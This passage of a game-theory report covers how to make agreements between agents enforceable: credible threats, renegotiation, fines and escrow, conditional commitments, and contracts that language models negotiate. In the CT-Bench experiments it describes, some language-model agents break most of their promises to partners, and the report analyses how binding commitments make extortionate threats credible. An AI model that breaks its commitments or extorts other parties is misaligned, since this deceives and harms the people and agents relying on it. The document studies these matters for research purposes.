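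Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, state the folk theorem in a form that covers such cases. They use Wen's "effective" min-max value. Two agents have equivalent utilities if one agent's payoff is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Write N(i) for the group of agents whose utilities are equivalent to agent i's, including i itself. Then

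effective guarantee of i = min over all agents' actions of [ highest payoff that i could get if any one agent in N(i) changed its action ]

The ordinary guarantee lets only agent i respond to what the others do. The effective guarantee lets any agent that shares i's interests respond on its behalf. In the matching game, the effective guarantee is 1/4. The two guarantees are equal if no two agents have equivalent utilities. In a two-player game, they can differ for one of the agents, but they rule out the same outcomes. The perfect folk theorem needs no dimensionality condition if it uses the effective guarantee instead of the ordinary one. In a group of more than two agents, a principal with two agents that have the same interests may therefore be harder to threaten than a principal with one agent.

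Identical payoffs don't always raise the guarantee. In the Hell thought experiment, the caged prisoners all have the same payoff, but their effective guarantee is −99.3, the same as their ordinary one. Each prisoner can cool the room by the same amount, so it makes no difference which of them responds.

### How harsh a credible threat can be

Abreu shows, in work that Fudenberg and Maskin draw on, that the agents need to consider only one threat against each agent, which is to switch to the subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for it. They make this switch whenever that agent departs from the plan, no matter what happened earlier. If any credible plan can sustain an outcome, a plan of this form can too.

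In the running game, a victim that fails to punish gets 1 a round under joint violation, but would get 0 if exploited. Suppose the agents agree that a victim that fails to punish must comply from then on while the other violates. The victim then stands to lose 3 a round instead of 2, so joint compliance becomes sustainable from a discount factor of 1/7 instead of 1/5. The same kind of threat can sustain exploitation. If B is exploiting A and fails to punish A for deviating, they swap roles and A exploits B. B then stands to lose 4 a round, so exploitation becomes sustainable from a discount factor of 1/9. The threat of moving to a bad equilibrium can therefore sustain other bad equilibria as well as good ones.

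A harsh threat may also require the punisher to act at random, as in matching pennies, where a predictable player would lose. Such a threat is harder to make credible, because an agent randomises willingly only if it is indifferent between the actions it might take. If one action gives it a lower payoff now, the other agents have to make up the difference later, and the right amount depends on the exact discount factor. Agents may not know this number, for instance because they don't know how long they will keep dealing with each other.

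In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study plans that are optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor. They prove that if an agent randomizes among actions in such a plan, each of those actions must give it the same payoff in the current round. This limits the available punishments and can raise the lowest payoff that the others can force on an agent.

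In one of their examples, player 1's ordinary guarantee is 1/2. To impose it, player 2 would have to mix the actions L and R equally. But R always gives player 2 a higher payoff in the current round, so player 2 cannot be indifferent between them. The harshest mixture that meets the condition uses L and a third action, and leaves player 1 with 3/4. Without randomising, player 2 could hold player 1 to no less than 1. A folk theorem holds for this stricter guarantee when the agents observe each other's actions perfectly and a dimensionality condition is met. The running game is unaffected because B can hold A to −2 with a fixed plan to violate and punish.

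### Agents that would rather forgive

Subgame perfection rules out threats that one agent would gain by abandoning alone, but it allows threats that both agents would prefer to abandon together. If both agents respond to a violation by violating forever, each gets 1 per round, whereas each would get 3 if they returned to compliance. The violator can propose that they overlook the violation, and the victim gains by agreeing. But an agent that expects to be forgiven gets 4 by violating now and 3 per round afterwards, so it violates, and it can do the same again later.

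*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) gives an example in which two players meet twice. In the first round, each gets 4 if both cooperate, but either could get 5 by deviating alone. The second round has a good equilibrium worth 3 to each player and a bad one worth 1. If the players care enough about the second round, they can sustain cooperation in the first by threatening to play the bad equilibrium after a deviation. But once the second round arrives, both prefer the good equilibrium whatever happened before. If they can talk again at that point, they will agree to play it, so the threat is not credible and cooperation in the first round fails. The threat works only if the players can stop communicating after making their agreement, and agents that share a chat channel may be unable to do that.

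The plan that works from 1/5 has the same weakness. After a violation, both agents gain by skipping the punishment, since the victim saves 0.5 and the violator saves 3. To prevent this, the plan has both agents violate for good if the victim is lenient, so the violator must retaliate against the victim for letting it off. According to a review of van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), the usual proof of the perfect folk theorem has the same feature, in that punishing is rational for the punisher only if the original deviator would punish it for not doing so.

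Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, and Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same stricter test. A subgame-perfect equilibrium passes this test, and is called weakly renegotiation-proof, if the agents never reach a point at which both would strictly prefer to switch to another part of their own plan. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) derives from this definition the rule that an agent must get at least as much while punishing as it gets when everyone keeps to the agreement.

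### Penance

In the running game, agents can meet this rule without using the punishment stage. After a violation, the violator complies for one round of penance while the victim violates, and then both go back to complying. The victim gets 4 in the penance round instead of 3, so it has no reason to forgive.

An agent that violates the rule gains 1 in the current round but gets 0 instead of 3 in the next. This loss deters it if 1 ≤ 3δ, meaning the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. The deviator must also be willing to do its penance. If it violates the rule again instead, it gets 1 rather than 0 in that round, but it must restart the penance and so gets 0 rather than 3 in the next. The condition is again 1 ≤ 3δ.

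The threshold is the same as for permanent joint violation, so protection against renegotiation does not require the agents to be more patient here. Farrell and Maskin (1989) report that van Damme, in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, proved that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in general, cooperation is renegotiation-proof for exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect.

Farrell and Maskin give a general condition for threats to punish to be credible between two patient agents. For each agent, there must be a pair of actions that keeps that agent below its agreed payoff, even if it responds as well as it can, while giving the other agent at least its own agreed payoff. *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies an incorrect step in the proof that this condition is sufficient and gives a correct proof under slightly stronger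 conditions.

The condition is hardest to meet for very unequal agreements. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that compete on price and agree to share the monopoly profit. Patient firms could sustain any split that gives both of them something if they couldn't renegotiate, but when they can, each must get almost a third of the profit. A firm that has nearly all the profit cannot hold the other to such a small share without lowering its own profit. In a market where firms compete on quantity, the minimum share is only a ninth.

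Exploitation in the running game fails in a similar way if the agents can talk between a violation and its punishment. B already gets 4, the highest payoff in the game. Any punishment that deters A must push A below 0, and it would also leave B with less than 4. After a violation by A, both would therefore rather drop the punishment and carry on as before. An agent in A's position benefits from being able to talk, because renegotiation undoes B's threat but leaves penance intact.

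Weak renegotiation-proofness does not guarantee a good outcome. A plan in which the agents violate the rules in every round, regardless of the past, passes the test because it has no better part for them to switch to. Farrell and Maskin also define a strong version, which compares an equilibrium with all other weakly renegotiation-proof ones, but some games have no equilibrium that passes it. They doubt that either version suits more than two agents, because some agents might renegotiate without the rest.

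### Free redrafting

A punisher that is free to propose new terms may also abandon a punishment without any talk of forgiveness. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) studies this in a model of consensus decisions, where a proposal passes unless someone vetoes it. Two members take turns to propose. A proposal of size x raises the proposer's payoff by x and lowers the other member's by x, and a veto lowers the payoff of the member that casts it by c.

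A member may accept a proposal that costs it more than a veto would, because it will be the proposer in the next round. Accepting a proposal of cost x every time it responds costs it x / (1 + δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. If any veto or proposal of the wrong size leads the members to pass only empty proposals forever, the responder accepts any x up to c(1 + δ), where c is the cost of a veto. With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, this limit is 0.9.

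During the punishment, however, a proposer that can draft freely does better by asking for 0.5 than by submitting empty proposals. The other member would lose 0.5 by blocking this, and its response would not change what happens later, so it lets the proposal pass. Because the proposer gains by breaking off the punishment, the threat that supported 0.9 is not credible. The members can still agree on 0.5 in every round.

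Van Elteren and Kleshnina find that the threat remains credible if the members can choose only between the agreed proposal and an empty one. A minimum size for substantive proposals or a charge for changing them can also keep it credible. Agents that want a credible penalty may therefore have to limit what they can propose after a violation, which would make it harder to adapt the rule later.

In a second version of the model, a threat can become less credible when members have more to gain from future rounds. A member in a dispute is supposed to veto demanding proposals, but letting one pass gives it a 65% chance of ending the dispute. With a discount factor of 0.9, the veto is credible only if the chance of another round is between about 22% and 34%. Above this range, the member would rather let the proposal pass, because it has too much to gain from restoring the relationship.

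Van Elteren and Kleshnina also had pairs of simple learning programs play this version for two million rounds. The programs often reached agreement, but in many pairs one program could have gained by departing from the rules they had learned. Frequent agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that their threats are credible.

### Who does the punishing

With more than two agents, each can hope that another will punish. Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues, in *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, call punishment a second-order public good because the punisher bears the burden and the whole population may benefit.

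Suppose that a violation ends an agreement unless at least one agent punishes it. An agent that punishes loses 0.5, and each agent would lose 2 a round without the agreement. At a discount factor of 0.5, the losses from the next round on have a present value of 2. If the agents cannot coordinate and all behave alike, each punishes with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between punishing and not punishing. The chance that none of the others punishes is then 1/4, since 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. With two potential punishers, each fails to punish a quarter of the time, so about 6% of violations go unpunished. With nine, about 21% do. An agreement can avoid this by naming the punisher in advance.

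Another remedy is to punish those who do not punish, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm. In the simulation by Mahmoud and colleagues, an agent that spares a violator risks a penalty from agents that see it do so. Each agent learns from its own payoffs how often to violate and how often to punish. The agents can also adjust a penalty to the violator's record, which matters because heavier penalties reduce the punisher's own payoff more.

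Mahoney and Sanchirico (2003), in *Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law*, argue that punishing agents that fail to punish removes the free-rider problem in theory. They criticise legal scholars for relying on tit-for-tat, which gives third parties no reason to punish. They prefer a rule called "defect-for-deviate", which treats an agent that fails to punish as a deviator, so the others punish it in later rounds.

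A plan to punish violators, and to punish any agent that fails to do so, may not be credible once a violation has occurred. The plan depends on each agent still believing that the others will follow it after one of them has visibly departed from it. A violation that the plan should have deterred is some evidence that the agents are not following it, and a punisher that draws this conclusion may no longer expect to be punished for leniency.

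### Purpose-built punishers

A designer can make a threat to punish credible by building agents that always punish violations, whether or not punishing benefits them. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine a warehouse in which robots from different designers share tools. A new designer programs its robot to save time by not returning the tools. The original designer can program the robots it controls to punish any robot that breaks the rules. If every other designer knows this and the punishment is large enough, a designer gains nothing by having its robot break the rules, so the original designer's robots never have to punish.

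The paper's numerical example is a prisoner's dilemma in which agents meet at random in pairs. Two agents that obey the rule get 2 each. A violator gets 10 against an obedient agent, but −5 against a punisher, which violates the rule in return. If a share q of the agents it meets are punishers, the violator gets 10 − 15q on average, which is less than 2 only if q is above 8/15. To deter violations, the designer therefore needs punishers in more than half of the violator's encounters, and all of them must recognise the violator.

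The designer still pays for any punishment that the robots carry out, so it has reason to make punishment cheap. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, propose to choose the punisher's strategy as follows:

maximise the punisher's payoff, subject to: the offender's payoff, when it responds as well as it can, is at most θ

The cap θ sets how severe the punishment is. A min-max punishment makes the offender's payoff as low as possible, no matter how much this lowers the punisher's own payoff. A Stackelberg punishment maximizes the punisher's payoff within the cap.

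Cooper and colleagues tested this in an online game in which a person and a simulated self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite sides. People earned up to 13 cents a round and lost a cent for every two seconds they took. For one group, the car always backed off if the person drove onto the bridge out of turn. For the other group, the car backed off too, but in the next round it retaliated by driving so slowly that the person could earn only 2 cents, and then finished its crossing. The min-max punishment would have been to block the bridge indefinitely.

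All 16 people who bullied the cautious car did so more than once. Of the 31 who bullied the retaliating car, 14 did so only once. The retaliating car also honked throughout the punishment round, so the experiment did not separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay.

In the running game, the punishment of 3 is larger than it needs to be, since the violator gains only 1. If the victim uses a random draw that both agents can see to decide whether to punish, punishing slightly more than one violation in three is enough to deter them all. The victim's average loss from punishing falls from 0.5 to about 0.17 per violation. But the victim needs to be just as patient as before, because it still loses the full 0.5 each time it punishes.

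### Specialised enforcers

A group can also appoint an enforcer that has its own interests and so needs a reason to punish. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018) compares such enforcers with community enforcement, in which the other members respond to a violation by withdrawing cooperation. In the paper's model, producers choose how much to contribute to a common benefit, which the enforcer shares. The enforcer can hurt any producer that contributes too little, at some immediate loss to itself. If it doesn't, all the producers stop contributing, and it loses its share.

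When enforcers can inflict enough harm relative to what they give up to inflict it, the best arrangement does not use community punishment against producers. The enforcer punishes a deviating producer once, as harshly as it is willing to, and everyone returns to cooperation in the next round. Withdrawing the producers' cooperation as well would hurt the deviator more, but the enforcer would then be willing to punish less harshly. It punishes only to keep the future benefits of cooperation, and those benefits would shrink after every violation.

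In the running game with the victim as enforcer, if both agents return to compliance immediately after the punishment, the victim is willing to give up 0.5 to punish when its discount factor δ is at least 1/5. If both agents first violate for one round as an additional penalty, the benefit of saving the agreement starts one round later. The condition becomes 0.5 ≤ 2δ² / (1 − δ), which holds only when δ is at least about 0.39. If the additional penalty lasted forever, the victim would have no agreement to save and would never punish.

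Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that if enforcers are less effective, the group should combine the enforcers' punishments with some community enforcement. In the basic model, this community enforcement is repentance, meaning that the deviator contributes more than the others in the round after its violation. Shutting the deviator out of the benefits works better than repentance, if the members can do it.

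Enforcers can form a hierarchy in which higher ones punish lower ones for failing to act. Then only those at the top need to act out of fear that cooperation will collapse. But the threat of collapse is open to renegotiation, because if an enforcer fails to act, the producers would do better to keep cooperating, or to replace the enforcer, than to stop contributing.

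## Penalty clauses that execute automatically

An automatic penalty clause avoids the credibility problem by taking the decision to punish away from the agents. Suppose A and B each deposit 1.5 with an escrow service, a third party that holds money until someone has met a condition. The service returns a deposit only if its owner complied with the rule. B cannot hope for leniency from A, because A does not decide whether B gets its deposit back.

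The clause works only if there is an enforcer, a description of the violation that the enforcer can apply, and something the violator can lose. In the database example, the enforcer could be the program that counts queries, the description could be "more than a thousand queries in an hour", and the violator could lose a prepaid balance. The program couldn't enforce a rule to "use the database fairly", because that rule doesn't specify anything to count. We assume for now that the enforcer always has a correct record of what each agent did, so it never fines a compliant agent by mistake.

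### Burning the fine or paying it to the other agent

In the running game without the punishment stage, violating the rule raises an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other agent does. A fine above 1 therefore makes compliance a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice in every case. The violator pays either a burned fine, which nobody receives, or compensation to the other agent. The table shows both versions with a fine of 1.5 and lists A's payoff first.

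| | No clause | Burned fine of 1.5 | Compensation of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A complies, B violates | 0, 4 | 0, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| A violates, B complies | 4, 0 | 2.5, 0 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Both violate | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Each agent's guarantee | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

With either fine, both agents comply and neither pays anything. The fines differ in what A gets if B violates anyway. With a burned fine, A gets 0 by complying and −0.5 by violating too, so the most it can guarantee itself is 0. Without the clause, A could have secured 1 by violating in return, but the clause fines it 1.5 for doing so. With compensation, A gets 1.5 by complying, which is more than it could guarantee itself with no agreement.

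The lower guarantee matters if B malfunctions, if B's operator wants to hurt A, or if B uses the threat of violating to win a concession on another issue. It does not matter if B only pursues its principal's interests in this game, because joint compliance now gives B its highest possible payoff. If A complies and B violates, B loses 0.5 and A loses 3. These are the same losses as in the punishment stage, so the burned fine has in effect given B a way to punish A by accepting a smaller loss itself.

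Under compensation, A's guarantee equals the fine, up to a fine of 3. At 3, A does equally well whether or not B complies. Above 3, A would gain from B's violation and so would have a reason to provoke one or falsely allege one.

A burned fine is also easier to undo than compensation. Once B has violated the rule, A gains nothing if B's 1.5 is destroyed. If the escrow service accepts joint instructions, the two agents can have the money released and split it equally. B then ends up with 4 − 0.75 = 3.25, more than the 3 it would have had by complying, so an agent that expects this deal will violate the rule. To prevent this, the enforcer has to refuse to release the money even when both agents ask. Compensation doesn't have this weakness, because A would have to give up everything that B saved.

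A fine below 1 does not deter violations in a single round, but it helps sustain compliance when agents meet repeatedly. With a burned fine of 0.5, a lone violator gets 3.5, and each agent gets 0.5 if both violate. The threat of permanent joint violation then sustains compliance at discount factors of at least (3.5 − 3) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 1/6, compared with 1/3 without the fine. With compensation of 0.5, the threshold is slightly higher, at 1/5, because the two payments cancel out when both agents violate, which makes joint violation a weaker threat.

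### Losing contracts

Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, studies agreements that consist only of burned fines. In the paper's example, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. A suspect's payoff is 11 minus the years served, so each gets 10 if both stay silent and 6 if both confess. A lone confessor gets 11 and the silent suspect gets 1.

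Before the questioning, the suspects sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. A lone confessor's payoff is now 5, and joint confession gives each suspect 0. Silence becomes the dominant strategy, and both suspects get 10. But the payoff each can guarantee, whatever the other does, falls from 6 to 1. Before the contract, a suspect whose partner confessed could get 6 by confessing too. Under the contract, that suspect gets 0 by confessing and 1 by staying silent.

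Fligler sets the fine with a formula:

fine = max over the others' actions of [ payoff from violating − payoff from complying ] + a small margin

Confessing saves a suspect one year if the partner stays silent and five if the partner confesses. The fine must therefore exceed five years to deter confession in both cases, and a margin of one year makes it six. A two-year fine would make joint silence an equilibrium, but joint confession would also remain one. Since the payoffs determine the fine, the players only have to decide whether to sign.

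His main theorem extends this to any number of players, provided that the game between any two of them is a prisoner's dilemma whatever the rest do. A losing contract with large enough fines then makes joint cooperation the only equilibrium. It is also a strong equilibrium, which means no group gains by deviating together, even if its members can pay each other. Both properties still hold if outside circumstances remove some of the players' more cooperative options.

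Fligler's condition excludes many group dilemmas. In a standard public goods game, each player can contribute to a fund that multiplies the contributions and divides the result equally among all players. With ten players, the game is a dilemma whenever the multiplier is between 1 and 10. The condition requires a multiplier above 5, because any two players must gain by contributing together, even if nobody else does.

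He prefers burned fines to compensation because, in larger groups, the recipients of compensation may want others to break the rule. In one of his examples, three players get 7, 7 and 11 if all cooperate, and 16, 5 and 3 if only the first defects. A fine of 10, shared equally between the other two, changes the payoffs from defection to 6, 10 and 8, which deters the first player. But the second player now gains 3 from the defection, so it can pay the first player 2 to defect, which leaves all three with 8. The first two are then better off than under cooperation, and the third has lost 3. If the fine were burned, the second player would have no gain to share.

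Another of his objections to compensation depends on how the fines are divided. In a different three-player game, two defectors pay their fines to each other and a lone cooperator receives nothing. If the fines are equal, they cancel out, and joint defection remains an equilibrium. A clause that paid the fines to players who cooperated would avoid this problem.

Fligler also calls signing strictly dominant when the contract takes effect only if everyone signs. But he defines this by comparing the game's equilibria with and without the contract. Under the ordinary definition, signing must be better whatever the others do. In the running game, signing raises A's payoff from 1 to 3 if B also signs but makes no difference if B refuses, so it is only weakly dominant. The comparison also leaves out the fall in A's guarantee, because it covers only outcomes in which B complies once both have signed.

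The contract must take effect only if everyone signs. If it bound each signer separately and only A signed, A would comply to avoid the fine, B would violate without being fined, and A would get 0.

The paper proposes a milder contract for players who might later be unable to cooperate. It reduces any fine that would push a player below its payoff in the original equilibrium. It also protects a player that cooperates more than everyone else by automatically switching that player to a less cooperative action. In the running game, a violation by either agent would switch the other to violation too, so each would get 1, which is enough to deter violations without a fine. The switch also restores the guarantee of 1, but it makes joint violation an equilibrium again, because an agent that expects the other to violate gets 1 whatever it does.

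### Commitments that depend on the other agent's commitment

Such a switch is a conditional commitment, in which one agent's action depends on what the other has committed to. These conditions can be circular. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment but not on the resulting action.

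They illustrate this with a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and a spouse who switches to a tough one gains nothing because the other's flexible lawyer then becomes aggressive. This gives the couple the effect of tit-for-tat in a single round.

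Either spouse can also appear without a lawyer, and the other spouse's lawyer then cannot react to how the unrepresented spouse will behave. Kalai and colleagues call commitments voluntary if every player has this option. In the running game, an agent can always violate without committing to anything and get at least 1. Voluntary commitments therefore leave this guaranteed payoff unchanged, unlike a burned fine that the agent has already agreed to.

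The theorem shows that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a single set of voluntary commitments that can produce, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they can guarantee themselves. The Nash folk theorem for repeated games covers nearly the same outcomes, but commitments can produce them in one round, even if the players are impatient.

In the proof, each player submits a fall-back action, a number between 0 and 1, and a lottery over joint outcomes. If both submit the same lottery, they add their numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use what remains to draw the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the lotteries differ, each player takes its fall-back action.

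In equilibrium, both players name the target lottery, pick their numbers at random, and draw their fall-back actions from the strategy that holds the other player to its guarantee. A player that names a different lottery therefore gets at most its guarantee. Neither player can manipulate the draw by choosing its number, because adding any fixed number to a random one and keeping only the fractional part gives another random number.

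As in repeated games, the players can reach unfair outcomes. In the running game, the lottery could have A comply and B violate with probability 2/3, and have both comply otherwise. A's expected payoff would then be only its guarantee of 1. A has no reason to refuse, because B would then fall back on violating, and A would get no more than 1. Joint violation is also an equilibrium.

With the punishment stage, B can do even better. Its fall-back action can be to violate and always punish, which holds A to −2. A will therefore accept an agreement under which A always complies, B always violates, and A gets 0. Without binding commitments, B's threat would not be credible in a single round. Automatic execution makes extortionate threats credible as well as fair ones, and which agreement the agents choose depends on bargaining.

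Kalai and colleagues note that, with more than two players, the theorem uses the lower guarantee that applies when opponents coordinate their punishment. They also show how two parties can agree on a fair coin toss without a mediator. Each party publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the other party cannot work out which, but whoever published the number can easily prove it later. The result is heads if both products have the same number of prime factors and tails otherwise.

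Software agents can also base their actions on each other's code. In program equilibrium, a model Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. For example, A's program could comply if B's program is an exact copy of it and violate otherwise. If B submits the same program, both comply, and neither gains by submitting a different one.

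Kalai and colleagues report that Tennenholtz's result reaches only individually rational payoffs that the players can produce by randomising separately. Players can sometimes get much more by randomising jointly. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2 on average. If only one gives way, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. If both give way, both get 0. In a symmetric equilibrium, the players can get at most 3.125 each by randomising separately, compared with an average of 5 each if a shared lottery picks who gives way.

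Conditional commitments work only if each party can see what the other has committed to. An agent that publishes one program and runs another has not committed to anything. A rule that requires identical programs would also fail if two developers wrote the same policy differently. Even the true code may not determine what a language-model agent will do, because its outputs vary. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that revealing one's strategy or source code may also be impractical.

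### Promises to pay

Agents can also promise each other rewards for complying. Suppose each agent in the running game promises to pay the other 1.5 if the other complies. If both comply, the payments cancel out, and if only A complies, B pays A 1.5. The payoffs are the same as under the compensation clause.

In less symmetric games, rewards can be more expensive than fines because agents have to pay rewards even when everyone complies. In another of Fligler's examples, cooperation gives one player 7 and the other 5. The first must promise a reward of more than 4 to stop the second from defecting, while the second has to promise only slightly more than 2. Even if the second promises 3, the first ends up with less than 6, whereas a fine would have left it with 7.

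Binding promises can also make the players worse off overall. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) explain a result of Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie with a game in which two drivers approach each other. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, each gets −10. If only the first swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. The first driver can commit to going straight by imposing a penalty on itself, a promise to pay the second driver 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. Going straight is then always better for the first driver, so the second swerves. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay the penalty, but the drivers' total falls from 3 to 2.

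Geffner and colleagues prevent such moves by having players make promises over many rounds, with a small cap on what a player may pledge in each round. After each round, the players vote on whether to continue, and a single objection ends the process. They then play the game with all the promises made so far.

In one example, two players can keep an old arrangement worth 0 to each or adopt a new one worth 10 to the first player and −3 to the second. If they choose differently, each gets −2. A promise of 1 from the first player would be just enough to make the new arrangement an equilibrium, but it would leave the second player with −2, worse off than under the old arrangement. Under a cap of 1 per round, the first player can promise 1 in each of six rounds. The players then adopt the new arrangement and get 4 and 3. If the first player skips a payment, they stop and keep the old arrangement.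 This threat is credible because no single promise is large enough to stop the old arrangement from being an equilibrium.

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in general if the original equilibrium survives small changes in the payoffs. For some cap, the players can reach the highest possible total payoff and divide it in any way that leaves each of them better off than in the original equilibrium. Other equilibria remain, so the players are not guaranteed to reach this outcome.

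A further theorem shows that players that can only promise to burn money can reach any outcome that is better for all of them than the original equilibrium. In the running game, A and B could each pledge in each round to burn another 0.1 if it alone violates. After eleven rounds, a lone violation gives the violator 2.9, and joint compliance is an equilibrium. Joint violation gives each agent 1 throughout, so both can fall back on it if either stops pledging.

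### Contracts that learning agents adopt

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn simultaneously by trial and error, each to increase its own numerical reward. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues studied agents that could voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward. Such a contract works like the compensation clause, except that the agents learn its effects through experience. According to Wyse and colleagues, the agents in this line of work bargain only over a parameter of a fixed contract, as if A and B could negotiate the size of a fine but not what counts as a violation.

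Zhu and colleagues object that changing agents' rewards may not be feasible in practice, so they bind the agents' actions instead. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposals. If any agent declines, all act freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation the equilibrium that both agents prefer. Zhu and colleagues report that agents trained with their method learned to cooperate faster and earned more than agents trained with contracts that transfer rewards. The mechanism needs no penalty because no agent can depart from a plan once all have committed, but this requires control over the agents' actions.

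### Contracts that language models write themselves

Wyse and colleagues tested contracts whose terms language models negotiated in conversation. In their game, CT-Bench, two agents start in the same corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the goal in the opposite corner. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the corners. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise, it scores nothing.

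On 20 of the 80 boards, each agent can finish alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red agent can finish alone but the blue agent needs help. In the main version of the game, agents cannot swap chips directly. They can only promise to use their own chips for some of each other's later moves, and they are free to refuse when the time comes.

Before the first move, the agents had up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

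- A code contract listed which agent would pay for which square, and the game then made these payments automatically.
- A plain-language contract covered the same kind of terms, but a judge model reread the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether it covered the proposed move.
- A points contract obliged an agent that reached the goal to give the other up to 20 of its points.

The six models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and two sizes of Qwen 3. All date from 2025 and are now well behind the best models. Each model played against a copy of itself and was told to be selfish and to cooperate only if this raised its own score. The table gives averages over all boards and models.

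| | No contract | Code contract | Plain-language contract | Points contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score, as a share of the maximum | 77% | 89% | 75% | 78% |
| Games in which both agents finished | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Separate promises that agents broke | 32% | 29% | 33% | 30% |
| Negotiations that led to a contract | – | 80% | 87% | 92% |

Only the code contract clearly helped. With it, agents needed 38% fewer promises outside the contract, though they broke the remaining ones almost as often. In a version of the game where agents could swap chips on the spot and didn't have to trust a promise, code contracts raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. This suggests that most of the benefit came from solving the commitment problem.

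Plain-language contracts did worst on the boards where agents most needed each other, with each needing two chips from the other. Both agents finished in 46% of these games with a plain-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a code contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per agent on average, so their terms don't explain the difference. Agents had to arrange further help during the game, and those with plain-language contracts proposed less than half as many such arrangements as those with code contracts. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for agents with code contracts. The judge does not seem to have been at fault either. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among the 1,155 moves it approved, although they did not count moves it may have wrongly refused.

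On the boards where only the blue agent needed help, code contracts raised that agent's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the red agent's. Without a contract, the two agents never both did better on these boards than they could have done alone. With points contracts, both did better in only 10% of games, even though the blue agent could offer points for help. The terms of the points contracts were often very uneven. On 39% of these boards, only one agent stood to receive any points, whereas 49% of code contracts gave both agents the same number of squares. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the red agent negotiated a net 12.9 points when the agents could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when they could not.

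The effect of binding terms is clearest in matches between different models. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with the smaller Qwen model, which had broken 94% of its promises to a copy of itself, on boards where each agent needed the other. When Qwen moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. In these games, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points without a contract and 48.5 with a code contract. Qwen's average also rose, from 51.5 to 65.2.

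Code contracts lowered GPT-4.1's score from about 70 to about 60 when it played against Haiku, which kept all its promises. An agent with a reliable partner may do better without a detailed contract, perhaps because it can adapt its plans during the game.

A code contract also depends on the agents describing the terms correctly. In one sample negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the first offer was to pay a red chip for a blue square. The agents corrected this mistake over several turns, but both accepted the false claim that the blue agent could finish alone. Wyse and colleagues expect code contracts to work less well in volatile settings, where the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

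The experiment tested the automatic fulfilment of contracts more than punishment. An agent could not choose to break a code contract, because the game transferred the chips for it. The only penalty was a score of zero for an agent that had run out of the chips it owed. Wyse and colleagues propose extensions that include repeated games, more than two players and penalties for deliberate violations. Most results also rest on one run per board for each model. When GPT-4.1 played every board five times, the ranking of contract types stayed the same, but the share of its plain-language games in which both agents finished changed by ten percentage points.

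### What the penalty can fall on

Outside a game, no one can set an agent's score to zero. An agent has little of its own to lose if its operator can replace it freely, so the penalty must fall on something the operator cannot replace as easily.

A deposit is the most direct solution because the enforcer already holds it when the violation occurs. In the running game, suppose an agent pays a deposit of D at the start of each round and gets it back one round later if it complied. An agent that violates the rule gains 1 now but loses a refund worth δ × D today, so the deposit deters violations if D is greater than 1/δ. This works even if the agent changes its name after every violation, as long as each new name requires a new deposit.

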